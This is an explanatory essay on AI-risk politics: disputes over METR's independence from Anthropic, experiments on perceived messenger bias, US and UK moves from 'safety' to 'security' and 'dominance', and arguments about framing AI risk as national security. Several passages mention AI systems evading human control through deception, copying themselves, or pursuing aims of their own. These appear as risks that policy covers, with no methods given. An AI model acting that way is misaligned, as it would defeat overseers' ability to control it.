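Many attacks on Coxon and METR mention effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and calculation. Many of the AI safety nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area did grow out of the movement, and a few donors pay for much of their work. *Funders*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists grants worth about $34.6 million since March 2025 from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker linked to Moskovitz.

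In September 2026 the New York Post warned that Amodei and others calling for a slowdown had ties to effective altruism. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) then called the movement "cultish" and METR's roots "globalist". Readers who had never heard of effective altruism could tell from those words which side they were supposed to take, but neither word described how METR tests a model.

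President Trump gave an even clearer elite cue. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes a post in which he said the people warning about AI were the same ones who had warned about climate change, which he called a hoax. He predicted the public would soon learn these people were working for someone who did not have America's interests at heart. His followers already had a position on climate change, so the comparison gave them one on AI. Mother Jones is hostile to Trump, but it too describes the recent warnings as coming with varying degrees of "credibility or self-interest".

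The label also makes people who disagree look like a single group. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the nonprofit Encode AI, was one of the three advocates who quickly reposted Coxon's message. He later published nine complaints about Anthropic, including one about its draft bill, and Amodei answered him at length. One of the best-known lawyers working for safety groups would be unlikely to criticize Anthropic's bill if those groups existed to win the company the rules it wants.

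### The dispute over METR

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer host "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and named METR as an example. Two days later the writer Kevin Bass (2026) accused METR of being on Anthropic's payroll. He argued that Moskovitz's foundation holds Anthropic shares and funds the groups that support METR, so METR needs Anthropic to survive. He also claimed that the same money funds alarming journalism about AI, which makes Anthropic's models look powerful and creates demand for METR's services.

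Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* says the post alleging a conflict of interest had nearly 5 million views, but Protos had not checked whether it was true. Bass valued the Anthropic shares at more than $7.7 billion, which matches the top of Forbes' estimate of up to 0.8% of Anthropic, at a company valuation of $965 billion. Moskovitz said that all the shares belonged to the foundation and brought him no personal benefit. His response addresses the suggestion that he was enriching himself, but not the suggestion that METR's donors have a stake in Anthropic's success.

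METR's own account contradicts the claim about the payroll. METR says it is funded by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use large amounts of free access to the companies' models, and it receives money from Britain's AI Security Institute and from a small contract with the European AI Office. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is among the donors it names, although the list includes pooled funds and ends with "many others". Bass could still be right about some indirect dependence, but he has not shown how large it is.

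Sacks claimed that METR was too close to Anthropic to count as independent. The best evidence for this is personal ties. METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, who once shared a house with Amodei. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the independence rules for accountants.

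Gyges also objects that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can end its access at any time. Neither objection depends on personal ties between METR's staff and Anthropic's. METR has been open about such limits in the past. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* records its statement that nobody should say it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because it had worked under non-disclosure agreements and without the access that a proper evaluation needs.

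On the whole, METR's reviews of Anthropic count slightly against the charge that friendship made it lenient. In May 2026, months before the dispute, METR (2026) publicly criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports. It said that a survey Anthropic had relied on was little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In a later review METR again questioned Anthropic's methods but agreed that the risk was low. An evaluator that wanted to help a friend could criticise details and still approve the conclusion, but so could an honest evaluator of a low-risk model.

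On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. METR may say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. These terms are much better than the old non-disclosure agreements, but they don't address the small number of evaluators. Jacob Krell, a security specialist, welcomed the step but said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

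### Would professional auditors be more independent?

Sacks said on his podcast that professional auditors should oversee AI instead of nonprofits. That week, AI executives signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal and external review of their companies. On 6 October the Washington Post reported that Trump's allies were pushing safety advocates to the margins even as the administration adopted some of the advocates' recommendations. World Journal's Chinese-language summary of that report, *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, adds that Trump had just put Sacks on a new task force with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Michael had compared the thinking behind extreme warnings about AI to that of a death cult. Brad Carson, whose nonprofit campaigns for AI regulation, replied that Trump's allies were trying to smear anyone who wanted meaningful rules.

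By this stage the two sides disagreed more about which outsiders should check AI companies than about whether any should. Mowshowitz notes in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety* that even Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said external auditing would be appropriate.

On 18 September, soon after Sacks's post about METR, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a large consulting firm, would test its models from inside the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic would pay Accenture directly, though it said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long run. Anthropic was also negotiating with METR, which would fund its own work.

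Accenture has far closer business ties to Anthropic than METR does. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic had announced a joint business group, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, Anthropic's model, and help clients adopt it. A damning report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. Accenture does not appear to meet one of their conditions, that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies.

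This does not rule out professional auditors in general, and Sacks's argument did not depend on Accenture. A big firm can supply more people than METR can. But professional status alone does not make financial auditors independent. The companies they audit pay them, and American law limits what else they may sell to those companies. AI evaluation has no such law yet. Apollo Research, which also tests models, generally asks developers to pay for its work, but it refuses any fee that depends on the result and excludes staff who have a financial interest in the company. Rules like these would make either a nonprofit or a consultancy more independent.

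### When it is reasonable to discount a source

Readers can reasonably trust a finding less if its source has an interest in that particular result. They should apply the same skepticism to findings they like, and reduce it when other people reproduce the result.

METR's critics have trouble meeting the first of these conditions because the interests they allege would bias METR in opposite directions. A stake in Anthropic's success would tempt METR to call its models safe, but loyalty to a movement that fears extinction would tempt it to call them dangerous. Bass tries to reconcile the two by arguing that alarm also makes Anthropic richer. His theory can then explain any result METR might publish, so no result could count against it. On the other side, Nvidia's sales are relevant to judging Huang's view that a slowdown is unnecessary. Build American AI's payments to influencers are a good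 reason to ignore the videos it paid for, but they do not discredit a sceptical scientist who never took its money.

One of METR's own studies can help check whether people apply their distrust evenly. METR's *Why donate?* describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them. Sceptics like this result because it suggests that AI is less useful than its fans believe. Anyone who cites it while calling METR a captured organisation should explain why they trust METR only when its results make AI look less capable. People who quote METR's alarming results and ignore this one should explain their selectiveness too. Conservatives who object to METR's friendships should also object to Accenture's joint business with Anthropic. Safety advocates who object to Accenture should admit that the researchers' letter covers ownership, business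 and payment but leaves out friendships and shared offices, where METR is weakest.

Reproducing a result helps most when the second group has different donors and friends from the first. Two nonprofits with the same main funder provide less reassurance than two with separate funders, and even Britain's AI Security Institute gives money to METR. Few outsiders can repeat a test on a frontier model without the developer's cooperation, so some distrust will often remain. Accusations need independent confirmation too. RedState and Asianet Newsable both retold the Pirate Wires story but relied on its evidence, so the three reports together are hardly stronger than the first alone.

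### Experiments on messengers

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether a source is less persuasive when people are told it favours the other party. In December 2025 and January 2026 they recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed the belief with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from sources that leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

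Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. People who saw the strongest warning also wrote more and argued harder. They may have been defending their side, but careful readers might also question a source more closely after hearing that it was biased.

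The researchers gave Democrats and Republicans opposite warnings about the same chatbot, so at least one warning was inaccurate. An accusation of bias can therefore reduce trust whether or not it is true. Still, people who saw the strongest warning changed their minds about 70% as much as people who saw none. The experiment suggests that calling METR partisan would make its reports less persuasive but not useless. However, the subject was economics and the messenger was a chatbot that answered people's objections, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for a written safety report.

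In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) studied a subject closer to AI risk, AI's effect on the environment. They gave 2,142 Americans either no text or a positive or negative text about that effect, attributed to a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's expectations of the effect by about 28 points when attributed to a scientist and 30 when attributed to a journalist. The positive text raised them by about 20 points with either attribution. The messenger made a difference to only one of the many outcomes measured, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge, and a single difference among so many could easily be chance.

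Nobody told these participants that the scientist or the journalist belonged to a political party or had money at stake. The result therefore suggests that replacing nonprofit researchers with professional auditors would do little for public trust if only the job title changed. It is weak evidence about how people would react to a report from an evaluator they had heard was a friend or business partner of Anthropic, because neither experiment tested that kind of tie.

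## From "safety" to "security" and "dominance" in American and British policy

Between 2023 and 2026 the American and British governments replaced "safety" with "security" when describing the dangers of AI. The American government also added "dominance", which is a national goal rather than a kind of harm. Britain mostly just changed its institute's name, although it also told the institute not to work on bias. The American change was more substantial. Federal testers still study cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the official description of their job no longer includes discrimination, AI-generated fakes or loss of control.

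### What "safety" covered in 2023

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order titled *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). The first of its eight principles was that AI must be safe and secure. This principle covered testing AI systems before release, threats to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and labels that would let people tell when a machine had made a picture or a text. Separate principles covered equity and civil rights, workers, consumers, and privacy.

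Biden's order made discrimination and safety hard to separate, though it did not strictly define discrimination as a safety problem. Its definition of "red-teaming", which means attacking a system to find its flaws, gave discriminatory outputs as an early example. Its passage on civil rights listed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies, next to an order on racial equity. The order also described the most dangerous models as those that could help amateurs make biological or nuclear weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. A politician who revoked the order to scrap its equity policy would also scrap its weapons policy.

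Two days later 28 countries and the European Union, meeting in England, issued *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They called fairness, privacy, bias and deceptive content "critically important" issues. They also described "particular safety risks" from frontier models, meaning deliberate misuse and failures of control, above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology. "Safety" could therefore mean broadly that AI treats people properly, or narrowly that the most capable models don't cause a catastrophe.

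### Why the word became suspect to Republicans

Social media companies had for years called the departments that remove posts "trust and safety". Conservatives who resented those companies for banning Trump had reason to hear "safety" as a euphemism for deleting opinions. Chatbots raised the same worry, because their developers decide which requests to refuse and how to describe disputed subjects. To enforce a rule against misinformation, someone must also decide what is false, and Republicans and Democrats did not trust the same people to decide that about elections or Covid-19.

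Trump's later order against "woke AI" cites a real example, an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. These inaccuracies resulted from the developer's attempt to make its pictures more diverse.

Some Republicans also objected on economic grounds. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* reported that groups representing Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing Congress to make the US AI Safety Institute permanent. JD Vance, then vice president-elect, had told a Senate hearing that over-regulation would help only established companies. Anyone who suspected regulatory capture would see the industry's support as a reason to oppose the institute.

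Neither objection is relevant to whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. But a person who distrusts the word "safety" may discount a finding about pathogens if it comes from an institute with that word in its name.

### "Dominance" in Washington and "opportunity" in Paris

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed order 14179, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). The word "safe" appears in the new order only where it gives the title of Biden's. Officials had to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and undo whatever stood in the way of the new policy.

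Trump's Order 14179 kept national security as a goal. It also kept the concern about bias but changed its meaning, calling for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It dropped civil rights, workers' interests and testing before release.

Trump did not define dominance, and his later phrase "dominance across many domains", in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), is no more exact. The word describes a country's position relative to its rivals, so no laboratory result about a model can show that dominance is a good or bad aim. But a result can still be unwelcome to officials who pursue dominance. If a test shows that an American model helps hackers, they may see a flaw to fix before customers find it or an advantage for China.

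Policies framed around security and dominance sometimes kept older concerns. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet on AI in national security, promises dominance but also calls civil liberties "non-negotiable" and says commanders are accountable for how they use AI.

Vance used the new vocabulary abroad on 11 February 2025, at a Paris summit that had grown out of the Bletchley meeting. According to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, he said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The threat he did describe came from America's enemies, and he wanted American AI protected from it. Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris* transcribes a passage in which he accused hostile foreign governments of using AI to rewrite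 history, spy on people and censor speech, and promised to stop them.

*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised Vance's speech for rejecting "speech-limiting" regulation. This suggests that at least some of his supporters saw an attack on "safety" as a defence of free speech.

### Britain changes one word

Engineers often use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against people who mean harm. Brakes that wear out are a safety problem, and someone cutting them is a security problem. Loss of control over an AI system fits badly under "security" because it can happen without an attacker. A government that replaces "safety" with "security" therefore has to say whether it still intends to study loss of control.

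Three days after Vance spoke, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Fortune (2025) reported that the government had also explicitly ruled out a focus on disinformation, but the announcement does not mention it.

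Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Yet eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls the new remit a significant departure, because the institute had set out in 2023 to explore all the risks, including social harms. Hogarth's account fits the institute's testing of new models better than it fits its founding promise. In November 2024, before either changed its name, the British and American institutes published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its four parts covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and how well the model's safeguards held, and none was about bias.

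Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of Parliament's science committee with details he had left out. He said his department would deal with bias through other programmes, including one that funds technical ways to reduce discrimination. He also kept loss of control in the institute's remit, writing that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The press release had not mentioned loss of control, so anyone relying on it could have thought the government was now worried only about criminals and hostile states.

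The institute's later work matches the letter and, at least on loss of control, supports Kyle's claim that the work wouldn't change. Besides testing whether models can copy themselves, the institute launched a £15 million fund in July 2025 for research on making AI systems follow human intentions.

Some critics objected to the institute's new partners more than to its new name. The AI Now Institute (2025), an American research group critical of the industry, saw a partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for military use. The government described the partnership as a way to assess the risks of frontier models. The two accounts are compatible, because knowing those risks would also help a ministry that wanted to use the models. However, the British institute's published remit does not include deploying AI in the armed forces.

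### The American institute nearly disappears

The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, had no power to compel companies and relied on voluntary agreements. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which allowed the institute to test their models.

In February 2025 news outlets reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Fortune described the institute as "effectively done for". Brad Carson, who campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios (2025) that losing so many technical staff would gravely undermine America's ability to lead in AI. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025) focused instead on the government's ability to study AI's dangers.

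These reports described a plan, and Axios noted that other agencies had dismissed people and then brought them back. The reports are good evidence that the institute's future was in doubt, but not of how many testers it lost.

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it within NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) quotes him complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and then promising that AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025) found this language "somewhat contradictory", and it is hard to see how a standard could keep products secure without limiting the people who make them.

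Under its mandate, CAISI must focus on "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It must also look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in AI from rival countries. The table compares that mandate with Biden's order and the new British remit. The order applied to the whole government, so its scope was broader than a single institute's mandate would be.

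| Subject | Biden's order, 2023 | CAISI's mandate, 2025 | British remit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | Named |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named | Named | Named |
| Loss of control | Named | Not named | Named in Kyle's letter |
| Discrimination | Named | Not named | Left to other programmes |
| Disinformation | Named | Only as foreign influence | Not named |
| Fraud | Named | Not named | Named |

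The word "demonstrable" could matter more than anything else in CAISI's mandate. Testers can already demonstrate that a model finds flaws in software, but nobody can demonstrate that a future model will escape human direction until such a model exists. On loss of control, the word therefore favours the waiting side of the evidence dilemma. The mandate does not forbid CAISI to study the question, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a research programme on controlling AI systems, with CAISI taking part. Loss of control thus remained a subject of federal research, although CAISI's remit, unlike the one Kyle gave the British institute, did not explicitly include it.

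CAISI continued to publish evaluations under its new name. In September 2025 it reported on the performance and security of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and on how often they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's account of events. CAISI was clearly still doing cyber testing and, in a way, still studying slanted content, though it was now looking for a foreign government's slant.

Testing before release also returned as a security measure. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed another order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which acknowledges that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to models 30 days before release,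 down from 90 days in earlier drafts. Trump's order imposes less on companies than Biden's, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their test results. But a company that agrees to take part gives officials access to the model itself, and they can learn more from that than from a report.

### Did NIST tell researchers to drop "AI safety"?

In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had changed its agreement with the institute's outside research partners. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'* reprints the article. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it expected of members, along with a passage about developing tools to label AI-generated content and trace its origin. It had instead asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic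 competitiveness".

The report is probably accurate. Its quotation closely follows the wording of order 14179, as one would expect if officials had revised the agreement to match. A month later, Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, wrote that the directive had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. Other coverage provides less confirmation than its volume suggests. For example, Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, credits Wired for the story, so her article doesn't independently confirm it.

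Some retellings went further than Wired's report, including Biometric Update's, which said NIST had instructed scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. Wired described a new list of expected skills and tasks, which showed partners what the government wanted but did not forbid them to study fairness on their own. A scientist hoping to work with NIST could still infer that such work was unwelcome. The deletion of the passage on labelling is the more serious change because it removed a task as well as wording.

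### Two meanings of "bias"

In July 2025 the administration extended the new meaning of bias to NIST's guidance and to federal purchasing. The AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its Risk Management Framework. A separate order, summarised in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), directed agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral.

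Researchers who study fairness usually use "bias" to mean that a system treats groups of people differently without good reason. They can test for it by giving a hiring program the same CV under a man's name and a woman's. Trump's order is about political slant, which a tester might measure by asking a chatbot to assess two presidents with similar records and comparing the answers. Both faults are real and measurable, and a model can pass either test while failing the other. Smith argues that bias in the first sense is a matter of science rather than ideology. She is right that the CV test has a factual result, but deciding how large a difference the law should allow involves values.

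Tech Policy Press complains that "woke" is not a technical term and that the order redefines neutrality through a political lens. Brookings goes further and calls the policy censorship that violates the First Amendment. That is too strong for a purchasing rule, since a government can specify what it wants to buy and companies can still sell other models to everyone else. But most developers would rather not maintain a separate model for one customer, so the government's preferences could affect the models the public gets.

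### A clearer mission or a smaller one?

Defenders of the British change said it made the institute's focus clearer, and the record mostly supports them. The institute had rarely tested new models for bias, another part of government took on that subject, and the institute's work on weapons, cyberattacks and control continued. Kyle's public explanation was less clear than the policy because he left out loss of control, which he mentioned only in a letter.

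MacKenzie made a similar case for the American change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, speaking for Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. He welcomed that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name and credited support from both parties. He is right that the mission continued in cyber and biological testing. Dropping "safety" from the name may also have helped the institute survive an administration that disliked the word, though nobody can check this.

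The American mandate did not become clearer, however. Besides testing models, CAISI must assess the state of international competition, oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help secure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". The same office is supposed to find faults in American products and promote American interests in selling them. Its findings may be sound, but a foreign reader has a new reason to discount a favourable report on an American model or a harsh one on a Chinese model.

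The American government also remained involved in disputes over speech. Biden's officials had worried about disinformation and discriminatory outputs. Trump's officials told agencies to reject models with an ideology the administration opposed, and had CAISI check Chinese models for propaganda. The British government came closer to staying out of disputes over speech.

Critics say that whole classes of harm are no longer studied. This is mostly wrong about Britain, where the government moved its work on bias elsewhere. The criticism is largely right that the American institute no longer studies discrimination or the labelling of AI-generated content, though universities and companies can still study both. If no federal body tests frontier models for discrimination, none will report finding any, and in a few years someone may cite the lack of findings as a sign that the problem was imaginary.

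### "Super intelligence"

In the most recent change of wording, Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The order exempts existing laws and documents, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. Trump told reporters that artificial intelligence "is like fake news", according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, apparently because "artificial" sounds fake to him. The Hindustan Times describes the order's aim as improving the technology's image while data centres and job losses were making it unpopular.

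The earlier changes narrowed or redirected what officials studied, but this one changes only the name for now, because the order defines "Super Intelligence" by the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including a program that suggests films. The president's science adviser has until 28 November to propose a new definition.

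People who study AI risk use "superintelligence" for something that does not yet exist. An opinion article in Talking Points Memo argues that Trump's use of the word makes the danger seem normal, speeds up the race with China and weakens warnings about superintelligence. The claim about warnings is the best supported. Someone who hears that superintelligence could escape human control may now reply that the government says it already has superintelligence, and nothing terrible has happened. The claim about the race is much weaker, because Trump wanted to stay ahead of China long before he changed the name.

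Using or avoiding the new term also signals which side a speaker is on. Trump later called those who refuse to use it "THE ENEMY!", and Elon Musk, who has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity, pledged to rename his company SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI. A scientist who writes "AI" in a report may now look like an opponent of the president before anyone has read the findings. In legislation, the order's definition would make a ban on "superintelligence" like the one Senator Sanders proposed cover the film program as well as the machines he fears, so anyone drafting such a bill will have to define the word in the text.

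## The case for and against presenting AI risk as a national-security matter

Officials who dislike talk of AI "safety" may still listen to a warning about national security. This makes security language useful for presenting evidence about cyberattacks and biological weapons, where there is an attacker to stop. It is much less useful for loss of control, which can happen without an attacker. It also invites the awkward reply that if the technology is that powerful, the country should build it before its rivals do.

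### What securitization means

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde asked how an issue comes to count as a security matter. They called the process securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes how this works. A speaker with authority declares that something valuable, such as a state, an economy or a species, may not survive. If the audience accepts this, it will tolerate measures that break the normal rules, such as suspending civil rights. If it does not, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move". Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver, which also requires a political community to come to share the speaker's view of the threat.

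The theory describes how people treat a danger, which may have little to do with its size. Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism, but after 2001 governments used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war.

The failed moratorium on state AI laws fits securitization theory well. Its supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). They named a threat to the nation and asked Congress to suspend the states' ordinary power to make laws. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* distinguishes audiences whose agreement the law requires from those that matter for political reasons. The Senate was an audience of the first kind, and it rejected the moratorium, though not necessarily because senators thought the threat wasn't real.

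For Floyd, an issue becomes a security matter when someone declares a threat and officials then act, citing that threat as their reason. Floyd rejects the requirements that an audience approve and that the threat be to survival. By that test, AI is already a security matter in the United States, because officials have restricted exports of chip technology to China on military grounds.

American officials can present AI as a national-security threat in two ways. They can describe the threat as the technology itself, which suggests restraint, or as a rival's lead in it, which suggests speed. A senator persuaded that "AI is a national-security issue" could take it to mean either.

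Buzan and his colleagues were wary of securitization because, according to E-International Relations, they regarded it as a failure to deal with an issue through normal politics. Some critics reply that climate change is grave enough to need emergency treatment, and people who fear extinction from AI could make the same argument.

### Does security language get evidence a hearing?

The case for presenting AI risk this way has two premises and a conclusion:

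1. Officials in both parties accept security threats as a reason to act.
2. Some AI risks are security threats.
3. Officials will therefore listen to evidence about those risks if it reaches them as evidence about security.

The Biden and Trump administrations disagreed about most of AI policy, but both wanted federal testers to study cyberattacks and biological weapons. However, the parties agree more about threats than about the agencies that deal with them. State legislators, for instance, split sharply by party over autonomous weapons and police use of AI. A warning from the Pentagon might therefore fail to persuade some Democrats who would have accepted it from a university.

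The second premise is clearly true of cyberattacks. They have attackers and victims, and governments already employ people to stop them. Testers can also observe the danger fairly directly by giving a model a copy of real software and seeing whether it breaks in.

Biological weapons fit the national-security framing nearly as well as cyberattacks. Abiri quotes a report from RAND, an American research organisation, which found that language models reduce the knowledge needed to make such weapons by supplying protocols and troubleshooting. The evidence is less direct than for cyberattacks, because nobody can responsibly let a novice try to make a deadly pathogen. Researchers test separate steps and infer whether a novice could complete the whole process, so a sceptic can accept every test result and still doubt that inference.

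AI accidents fit poorly into a national-security framing because they give a security agency no adversary to pursue. But the division between safety and security is partly artificial. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) point out in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that armed forces that adopt commercial models also take on weaknesses in the models' data and suppliers, which attackers can exploit.

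An advocate can fit loss of control into the national-security frame by describing the AI system as the enemy, but the audience must then accept the disputed claim that software might pursue aims of its own. Theft of the model by foreign spies is easier to present, but it is a different risk, and guards who keep thieves out of a data centre do nothing about a system that misbehaves inside it. One result is that the renamed American institute's mandate leaves out loss of control.

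American officials had words for failures that involve no enemy, and an official who now hears only about adversaries has lost some of them. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words appeared near each other more often than chance would predict in policy documents from 2023 to 2025. In the American documents, the words most closely associated with "safety" were "robustness" and "reliability", which describe whether a machine works properly.

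The conclusion therefore holds for cyberattacks, mostly holds for biological weapons and fails for the rest. Even where it holds, the evidence shows only that testing programmes survived a change of government, not that any official who doubted a finding came to believe it.

### The race argument, premise by premise

The race argument, that slowing down would hand a rival the lead, needs four premises:

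1. The rival will not slow down.
2. The lead decides the outcome.
3. Safety measures cost the lead.
4. Losing is more dangerous than haste.

The first three are factual, though two are partly forecasts. Abiri attacks the version of the argument that favours deregulation. Some American readers may discount him because he teaches law at Peking University, but many of his figures come from American sources that anyone can check.

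*The rival will not slow down.* China accepts some delay. It requires security assessments for public chatbots, and the Chinese technology company Baidu waited about six months for one. This does not show that China would agree to hold back its most capable models. The American and Chinese governments each confirm what the other expects by refusing international limits. Abiri reports that American officials reject a global pause because they expect authoritarian rivals to ignore it, while China opposes any international framework that might contain its progress.

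Abiri disputes the claim that the lead in AI decides the outcome, arguing that such leads do not last. His best evidence is Stanford University's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in about a year. These gaps narrowed while the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing capacity as China.

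These figures are too old to show where the gap stands in late 2026. They may also understate it, because two models that both score near the top of a test will have similar scores even if one would do much better on harder problems. A lead of a few months could still matter if AI systems began to speed up AI research, because early advantages would then compound.

Rapid catching-up is also a problem for both sides. If rivals copy an advance within months, a country gains little by racing, but holding back alone may delay the danger by only months.

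*Safety measures lose the lead.* Abiri disputes this, arguing that good rules often make companies faster. For example, the median American drug review took 26.6 months before a 1992 reform and about 9.9 months in the decade after 2012, by which time reviewers had fixed deadlines and more resources. But this compares a slow regulator with a quicker one, and drug companies might be quicker still with no reviews. One survey he offers as early evidence about AI rules actually asked investors about digital assets. Baidu's six-month wait, which he uses to show that China regulates too, is the kind of delay that supporters of the race argument fear.

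The premise is probably true of some measures and false of others. Complying with a duty to publish test results takes a developer very little time. A month of testing before release delays a model by at most a month, and the company can keep training its next model in the meantime. A licence that takes a year to obtain could cause a much longer delay.

The premise that losing is more dangerous than haste combines forecasts with values. Suppose racing would raise a country's chance of leading from 50% to 70%, and the chance that its own systems cause a catastrophe from 5% to 10%. Because racing adds 20 points to the first chance and 5 to the second, it is worthwhile only if losing the lead would be more than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. Researchers can refine these estimates, but they can't calculate how bad it would be to live in a world that a rival dominates.

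If the rival speeds up in response, the chance of leading goes back to 50%, but both countries now run the 10% risk. If the risks are independent and either catastrophe would harm everyone, the chance of at least one rises from about 10% to 19%. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions alarm the other and leave both less secure. It is also what Abiri means by "mutually assured" deregulation.

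### One finding, two conclusions

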